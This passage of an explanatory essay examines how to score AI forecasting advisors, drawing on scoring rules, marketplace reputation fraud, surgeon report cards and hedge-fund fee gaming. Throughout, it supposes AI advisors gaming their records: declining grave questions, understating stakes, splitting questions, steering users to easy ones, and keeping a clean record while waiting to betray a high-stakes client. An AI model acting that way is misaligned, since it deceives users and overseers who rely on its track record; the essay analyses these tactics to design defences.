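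If the forecaster is honest, she hires B, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the forecast for B. If he claims that B has only a 65% chance, she hires A, and he can expect credit for improving the Brier score of the forecast for A by 0.01. His lie lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%.

The solution is for the manager to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the score by the probability of the option she took. If d is an option's probability and s is the forecaster's expected score on it, the total expected score is

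d₁ × (s₁/d₁) + d₂ × (s₂/d₂) = s₁ + s₂.

The probabilities cancel out. The forecaster expects the same score as if the manager could try both options, so he gains nothing by influencing her choice.

Suppose the manager hires the developer who looks better 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The honest forecaster now expects 0.01 for improving A's forecast, even though the manager rarely hires A. If he lies and claims that B has a 65% chance, he still expects 0.01 for A but expects to lose 0.0225 for moving B's forecast 15 percentage points from the truth, so he does worse than if he were honest.

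Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be graded. Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen, because forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an option that will never be chosen.

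### The cost of choosing at random

Suppose an advisor correctly gives an option an 80% chance of success, but the firm takes that option only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the forecast adds nothing to the advisor's score. When the firm does take the option, it multiplies the Brier score by 100, so a success counts as 4 instead of 0.04 and a failure as 64 instead of 0.64.

The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation rises from 0.24 to 2.88, so the firm needs 144 times as many decisions to measure the advisor's accuracy as precisely as it could if it saw the option's outcome every time. The table shows how this changes with the probability, and what the random choices cost if the option is $5 million worse than the best one.

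| Chance of taking the option | Score multiplied by | Decisions needed for each one if the outcome were always visible | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | $2.5 million |
| 10% | 10 | 14 | $500,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 144 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,444 | $5,000 |

A lower probability makes bad decisions rarer but the record much noisier. With a 1% chance per decision, a firm has a 90% chance of never taking the option in ten decisions. Consequence weights add to the noise. If a major question has a weight of 100 and the firm also multiplies its score by 100, that question counts 10,000 times as much as a minor one and can dominate the record.

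Random choice is also hard to defend when lives are at risk. If the chance of a flood is 60%, staying costs the town an average of $29 million more than leaving. If the town stayed on one in a hundred such nights, chosen at random, it would lose an average of $290,000 per night over the full hundred and put residents in danger just to test an advisor.

The town would probably back out when that night came. An advisor that expected this would have no reason to be accurate about the consequences of staying. Reducing the probability further doesn't solve this if the advisor earns money for its score. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

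Random choice is more reasonable when two options look almost equally good. A firm that tosses a coin between two similar suppliers loses little and only has to double the scores. It should decide which choices are close before it sees the advisor's forecasts, so that the advisor can't influence which ones the firm leaves to chance.

### Alternatives to random choice

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of things related to each option's consequences that people can observe whichever option they choose. For example, a company choosing between two factory sites can see electricity prices in both regions, so it can check the advisor's price forecasts for the site it rejects. This won't reveal whether the advisor was right about local workers or building delays.

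The firm can also reward the advisor for good results as well as accuracy. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe a rule of this kind by Othman and Sandholm. If p is the stated chance that the chosen option will succeed, the advisor scores

2p − p² if it succeeds, and −p² if it fails.

A higher score is better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, where it equals q². In the two-treatment example, the advisor expects 0.36 for recommending the treatment that cures 60% of patients and 0 for recommending the useless one. The firm can then always take the best option, although the advisor has no particular reason to be accurate about the others. The rule also fails when several forecasters earn money by improving on one another's forecasts.

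Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every rule that encourages honest recommendations in this setting amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the project. In Othman and Sandholm's rule, the advisor in effect pays p² for 2p shares, each of which pays 1 if the project succeeds. With several advisors, the firm should not let any of them bet against the project, because an advisor who did so would profit if it failed.

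The drawback is that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how much it is worth on average. If it also rewarded an accurate forecast of a particular disaster, the advisor would have a reason to recommend options whose risks are easy to predict. A company planning a dam might care most about that forecast.

Scores based on results also depend on how good the available options are. An advisor to struggling companies may have a worse record than an advisor to thriving ones, even if it gives better advice.

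If the advisor gains from a particular decision, the scoring rule has to offset that gain. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops rules that do this by compensating experts when the decision goes against their interests. For example, if an advisor's developer would earn a $50,000 commission from one supplier, the firm could pay the developer the same amount when it chooses another. The firm must know about the commission to do this. The paper's method applies to forecasts of events that the decision doesn't affect.

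### Warnings that prevent the disaster

Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of failing this winter without repairs and a 1% chance with them, and its operator will repair it if the advisor puts the risk above 5%. Any figure above 5% then lowers the risk to 1%, and any other figure leaves it at 30%, so no single figure can be accurate once the operator has responded to it.

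The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards the mildest warning that gets the dam repaired. If the dam is repaired, the expected score is 0.094 for a 30% forecast of failure and 0.012 for a 6% forecast. But if the advisor has misjudged the operator and 6% isn't enough to prompt repairs, the dam stays in danger.

If an advisor warned of a 30% chance of failure at each of 100 such dams, and all of them were then repaired, about one would fail. The advisor would look like an alarmist even though its warnings had prevented about 29 disasters. Stake weighting makes this worse because it gives the most weight to the warnings that people are most likely to act on.

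The evaluator should instead ask for a separate forecast for each response, such as 30% without repairs and 1% with them. If the operator repairs the dam, the evaluator can score the 1% and mark the 30% as untested. The record will then show how many of the advisor's serious warnings remain untested.

Other forecasts help cause what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm, but a 97% chance if a forecast frightens them into withdrawing their money. Forecasts of 5% and 97% would both be accurate, with expected Brier scores of 0.048 and 0.029 respectively. Lower scores are better, so the advisor scores better by giving the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail.

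*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete, so that one gains only what the others lose. If two forecasters have the same information, a forecast that causes a bank run makes the outcome easier for both to predict, so neither gains an advantage. This reduces the incentive to manipulate events, but it doesn't show what would have happened if people had ignored the forecast.

### How well AI handles conditional questions

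Asking for a forecast for each response is useful only if the advisor is good at conditional questions. The main evidence is still the Forecasting Research Institute's year-old finding that AI systems did worse on such questions. Alexander gives no figures, but says the systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant.

The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They wouldn't guess whether AI is now better or worse at these questions than an average intelligent person. The Institute is working on a benchmark that should give a clearer answer within a few months, but FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

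Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose 20 of a country's 100 dams are weak. A weak dam has a 30% chance of failing without repairs and a 10% chance with them, while a sound dam has a 1% chance either way. Operators repair 18 of the weak dams and two of the sound ones. The average risk is then 9.1% for the repaired dams and 1.7% for the unrepaired ones.

Operators mostly repair weak dams, so an advisor would be correct to forecast that a dam is more likely to fail if its operator chooses to repair it. But an operator who left a weak dam alone because of this conditional forecast would triple the dam's risk of failure. The operator needs a causal forecast, which compares the same dam with and without repairs. If operators chose at random which dams to repair, the conditional and causal forecasts would agree on average, so random choice has a benefit beyond keeping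 forecasters honest.

FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* makes this distinction by recommending conditional forecasts for events outside the user's control and a separate tool for choices such as which vendor to pick. That tool forecasts the outcome of each alternative assuming the user deliberately chooses it.

Alexander suggests that AI could also approach a causal question by making many conditional forecasts that take other factors into account, such as the condition of each dam. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

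The Forecasting Research Institute is using the game Freeciv to study this problem, since replays can show what happens both when advice is followed and when it isn't. The study should show how much less accurate AI systems are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander sees no obvious reason why this loss of accuracy would differ in the real world, but that is an assumption.

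## How advisors can exploit stake-weighted scores

A proper scoring rule rewards an advisor for honest answers to the questions it is scored on. It doesn't stop the advisor from avoiding questions, or from waiting to cheat until the stakes make it worthwhile. The second problem appeared early in online marketplaces, where sellers earned good ratings on cheap goods and then cheated the buyers of expensive ones.

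### Good ratings from cheap sales

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *ReputationPro*, imagine a seller with 198 good sales of $1 SIM cards and two bad sales of $700 iPhones. Under eBay's method, which counted every rating equally, the seller would score 99%. A real seller in Australia used this trick to take more than A$10,000 from eBay users, and another in California took more than $300,000.

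If the site weights each rating by price, the good sales count for $198 and the bad ones for $1,400, so the rating drops to 12.4%. The site could also show ratings by price range, and someone about to spend $700 would then see two sales, both bad. Weighting by price is the marketplace version of a stake-weighted score, and showing price ranges is the marketplace version of a stakes-matched record. Zhang and colleagues favour price ranges, and would let the buyer narrow them further by product category and period. Their experiments tested how quickly a large site could calculate such ratings, not whether fraud would fall.

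A weak price weight achieves little. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, propose a weight that rises with the value of the sale, x:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.001x)).

A sale worth 100 has a weight of 0.52 and one worth 2,500 has a weight of 0.92. A sale worth nothing still has a weight of 0.5, and no sale's weight reaches 1, so no sale can count twice as much as another. In a weighted average, two honest sales worth 100 each would outweigh a fraud worth 2,500.

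### Cheating in simulated marketplaces

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested five published trust models in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate strategy. Fourteen days after paying, buyers learned whether the seller had cheated them, and they always reported the result truthfully.

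The table shows the average cheating seller's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A value above 100% means cheating paid better than honesty.

| Trust model | Cheating at random | Honest on small sales, cheating on large ones | Several attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta Reputation System | 63% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 613% |
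| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 578% |

Cheating on large sales worked against every model except Basic Trunits, which requires sellers to put up units of trust in proportion to the price of each sale. A seller earns more units if the sale is honest and loses the units put up if it is not.

Basic Trunits failed when cheating sellers combined three tactics across several accounts. They used some accounts to cheat on large sales. With others they behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then started again under a new name. A third group of accounts cheated from the first day. This third tactic defeated Basic Trunits by itself, earning 292% of an honest seller's profit, because the system gave every new account some trust to start with. The figures come from single runs, but Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs.

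An AI developer can't easily hide who it is, but it can retire a model with a bad record and release another. It can also enter many versions and advertise the luckiest. An advisor with a 20% error rate has an 11% chance of answering all of ten major questions correctly. If a developer enters 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 90%. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing the results of every version a developer enters. It can also give new entrants no trust at first, as *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) proposes for new sellers.

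### Declining grave questions

An advisor can protect its score without deceiving anyone if there is no penalty for declining to answer. The advisor in the running example got all 990 minor questions right and five of the ten major ones. If it had declined the major questions, it would have scored 100%. That would have raised its score by half a percentage point with equal weights, and by 25 points with a weight of 100 on each major question. Heavier weights therefore give an advisor more reason to decline the questions that matter most.

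Training can teach a model to decline high-stakes questions. Suppose the reward is minus the weighted Brier score for an answer and zero for declining. Any answer short of certainty then has a negative expected reward, and the penalty grows with the question's weight.

Some of the best evidence on avoidance comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations for each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so in principle a surgeon had no reason to refuse a risky case.

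Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared older patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They measured how ill patients had been by their hospital costs and days in hospital over the previous year. Relative to other states, both measures fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients, but not among heart attack patients, whom hospitals had to admit as emergencies. This suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients, and that the population had not become healthier.

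The sicker heart attack patients fared worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence that more of them died was weaker, since the increase was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm was greater, at least in the short run.

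They give three reasons why adjusting for risk might not stop surgeons from avoiding high-risk patients. Surgeons know things about a patient that the data leave out. Poor surgeons can make themselves hard to distinguish from good ones by taking healthy patients, for whom skill makes less difference. And a surgeon may fear a few unlucky deaths more than she values equally good luck. The first two reasons could apply to an AI advisor if it can tell which questions are harder than they look, and the third could apply to its developer.

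### Studies that dispute the surgeon results

In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found no sign that older New Yorkers were losing access to surgery. The share who went out of state for a bypass fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, and heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. In New York, deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationwide.

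These findings are inconclusive. Dranove and colleagues also found that bypasses became more common, but only among healthier patients. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on can fall while more people die overall. But Peterson and colleagues report that New York's surgical patients were becoming riskier over the period, which is hard to explain if surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients. The two studies cover different years, and Dranove and colleagues also include Pennsylvania.

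Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, studied a period when Pennsylvania's surgeons had reason to improve their figures but patients could not yet see those figures. Any change in who had surgery would therefore have come from the surgeons. The report card scheme lowered the death rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Choosing healthier patients and operating better would both have lowered it, so Chen and Meinecke conclude that neither happened.

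The evidence on public reporting in general looks more favourable. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) combined ten studies and found 15% lower mortality with public reporting, although results varied widely between studies. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcomes have improved modestly, but that avoidance of risky patients is the most consistently documented side effect. It cites a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less willing to do a high-risk bypass, whose results are published, than an equally risky operation whose results are not.

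On balance, the evidence suggests that some surgeons avoided some patients, but the effect on deaths is uncertain. Leivaditis and colleagues note that avoidance declined where authorities stopped counting patients whose hearts couldn't pump enough blood after a heart attack. Leaving the gravest questions out of an AI advisor's record would be a poor fix, because the record couldn't then help someone who has to ask one.

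### Scoring silence as a default forecast

A better remedy is to score silence as if it were an answer. Before asking the question, the evaluator chooses a default forecast, d, such as how often similar events happen. If the advisor declines to answer, the evaluator scores d with the question's full weight, w. If the advisor believes the probability is q, declining worsens its expected weighted Brier score by w(d − q)², the same as reporting d would. This penalty grows with the weight, so heavy weights now encourage the advisor to answer. For example, if the advisor believes 10%, the default is 50% and the weight is 100, an honest answer has an expected score of 9, while declining has an expected score of 25.

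For recommendations, the default can be whatever the user would have done without advice. The evaluator also has to count every major question that users ask the advisor, as Dranove and colleagues counted every heart attack patient and not only those who had surgery.

Under this rule, an honest forecast beats silence only on average. In the example, silence always scores 25, while an honest 10% scores 1 if the event doesn't happen and 81 if it does. A developer that fears a single terrible score may still train its advisor to keep quiet. Silence can also be best for the user, as when an advisor refers a difficult case to a specialist. How often the advisor declined major questions is therefore worth publishing next to the score.

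### Rare large risks

An advisor that does answer can improve its record by gambling. Marginal Revolution's *Hedge fund wizards* (2008) describes how a fund manager can do this by selling options. This brings in a steady income but occasionally causes an enormous loss, so the manager looks skilled until the loss comes.

Suppose a manager with no skill runs a $100 million fund. He sells options for $10 million that will cost the fund $110 million if the market crashes, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening each year. The price is fair, because 1/11 of $110 million is $10 million. The fund has a 91% chance of gaining 10% in a year and a 9% chance of losing everything. If he repeats this for five years, he has a 62% chance of showing a 10% gain every year.

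If his fee is 20% of the gains, he earns $2 million in each good year, and on average ten good years come before the crash. If the fund pays out its gains each year, he can expect to collect $20 million in fees, even though investors do no better than if they had kept their money in cash.

In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young prove that managers without skill can game every pay scheme meant to reward superior returns. Fair bets can multiply a fund by m with probability 1/m and lose everything otherwise. An unskilled manager can therefore copy any record of growth with a known chance of success, and until the loss comes, his returns are identical to a skilled manager's. Postponing bonuses, clawing them back or fining managers for losses doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager holds, because the imitator still keeps a substantial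 share of the fees. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, hedge funds are so exposed partly because of their secrecy, borrowing and use of derivatives such as options.

An AI advisor could build a record in the same way by recommending that a firm skip safety inspections. Suppose each inspection costs $50,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $10 million accident. Skipping it saves $50,000 but adds $100,000 in expected losses. After 50 such recommendations, there is a 61% chance that no accident has happened, in which case the advisor appears to have saved the firm $2.5 million.

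Foster and Young contrast pay schemes with performance measures, some of which nobody can manipulate. The firm should ask the advisor to give the probability of an accident with each recommendation, and score those probabilities. This helps only if accidents happen often enough to expose a false estimate. If there are none, the advisor who gave the lowest probabilities scores best, so the firm also needs an estimate of the risk from someone else.

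### Why first prizes reward extreme answers

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts earn the best average score, but a contest with one prize rewards only the top score. Suppose ten advisors are tied before a heavily weighted final question, and all believe the answer is 70% likely to be yes. If everyone says 70%, they stay tied and each has a 10% chance of winning a draw for the prize. If one says 100% instead, its expected Brier score on the question worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but its chance of winning the prize rises to 70%.

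The others can reason in the same way. Although all ten advisors believe 70%, the contest stabilizes when seven say 100% and three say 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, and none can do better by changing its answer.

Consequence weights make this worse by letting a few questions decide the contest. One solution is to award the prize by lottery, with each of N advisors having a chance of

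(1 + the others' average Brier score − its own) / N.

These chances always add up to 1. In the example, an honest advisor has a 10% chance of winning and one that says 100% has a 9.1% chance, so honesty is again best. But the lottery doesn't determine which advisor customers choose, and a developer may value the top place on a public ranking more than any prize. An evaluator can make the top place less valuable by listing advisors as tied when their scores are too close to separate.

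### Influencing the weights

An advisor that can't improve its answers may be able to change how much they count, most simply by understating the stake. If a firm estimates the stake after reading the advice, an advisor that calls a $5 million contract "routine, with about $100,000 at risk" may cut the weight of its possible error by a factor of 50. The firm should therefore record the stake before asking for advice.

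If that isn't practical, an auditor can check a sample of the weights. Suppose the auditor checks one question in ten, corrects any understated weight and adds a penalty. The advisor keeps its gain nine times in ten, so the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain to deter the advisor.

Splitting a large question into small ones can also change its weight. The table compares one question about a $1 million contract with ten questions, each about a $100,000 part of that contract.

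| Weighting method | One question | Ten questions, total |
|---|---|---|
| Money, in thousands of dollars | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Money, capped at $100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the stake in dollars | 6 | 50 |
| Matched record for $1 million to $10 million | Included | All excluded |

An advisor would want to split the contracts it understands and leave the others whole. Under a matched record, it would instead split the contracts it expects to get wrong, so that their stakes fall outside the matched band. Weighting by money keeps a contract's total weight the same after a split, but ten answers about one contract can still look like ten separate pieces of evidence. The evaluator can prevent all of this by treating each decision as a unit and dividing a single stake among the questions the user asks about it.

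An advisor might also steer users towards high-stakes questions with easy answers, such as whether a sound dam will still be standing tomorrow. An advisor that has got five of ten high-stakes questions right could raise its matched record from 50% to 95% by encouraging users to ask 90 easy questions with equally high stakes and answering them all correctly. Something similar may have happened in surgery. Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards increased a heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and that healthier patients accounted for all of the increase.

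Scoring each answer by how much it improves on the default forecast removes most of the benefit of adding easy, high-stakes questions to the record. If the default already gives a dam a 99.99% chance of standing tomorrow, agreeing with it adds nothing to the advisor's score. The firm using the advisor can also set in advance which decisions go into the record, such as every contract that needs the board's approval, so that the advisor can't choose them.

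### Sealed weights

Another defence is to hide the weights. Someone other than the advisor sets them before asking the questions, leaves them with a third party, and publishes them after the questions resolve. If two questions ask whether similar deliveries will arrive on time, the advisor can't tell which delivery would stop a factory if it came late, so it has to answer both questions carefully.

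Sealing the weights fails when a question's wording reveals the stakes. An advisor can tell without seeing the weights that a question about a dam above a city matters more than one about printers. If it guesses a weight of 1,000 for the dam and 1 for the printers, it will behave much as it would if it had read those figures. Kerr and Cohen's cheats also didn't need to know which trust model the buyers were using, because they ran all their attacks in parallel and lost nothing when one failed.

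Hiding the stakes from the advisor altogether would make its advice worse. An advisor can't recommend evacuating at a flood risk of 3% unless it knows that a flood would cost the town 50 times as much as leaving. Hiding is most useful for differences that don't affect the advice, such as how much weight the evaluator gives to each of several similar contracts.

### A question larger than the whole record

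All these defences depend on the advisor still having a reputation to protect. Kerr and Cohen point out that a seller who is about to leave the market can cheat as much as possible without consequence, and that most trust systems have no defence against this. An advisor is in the same position if it would gain more from one betrayal than from all its future business.

Suppose an advisor has correctly answered questions with total stakes of $100 million, and a government now asks it about a $1 billion dam. One wrong answer would cut its money-weighted score from 100% to 9%, but only after the damage was done. The regret bound for choosing among advisors was almost uninformative because there, too, one question had most of the weight.

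A perfect record can even make betrayal look slightly more likely. Suppose the government initially gives a 70% chance that the advisor is honest and competent, a 25% chance that it is incompetent, and a 5% chance that it is competent but waiting to betray the government on a question with stakes this high. A long enough perfect record rules out incompetence but doesn't distinguish the other two possibilities, because an honest advisor and a waiting one would give the same answers until then. The chance that the advisor is waiting therefore rises from 5% to 6.7%.

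Basic Trunits would block the transaction, because a seller can't make a sale larger than its trust will cover. The government could similarly refuse to rely on the advisor alone for any decision larger than its record. If betrayal would cost the full $1 billion, a 6.7% chance of it is an expected loss of $67 million, so an independent review that would reliably catch a bad answer is worth almost any realistic price.
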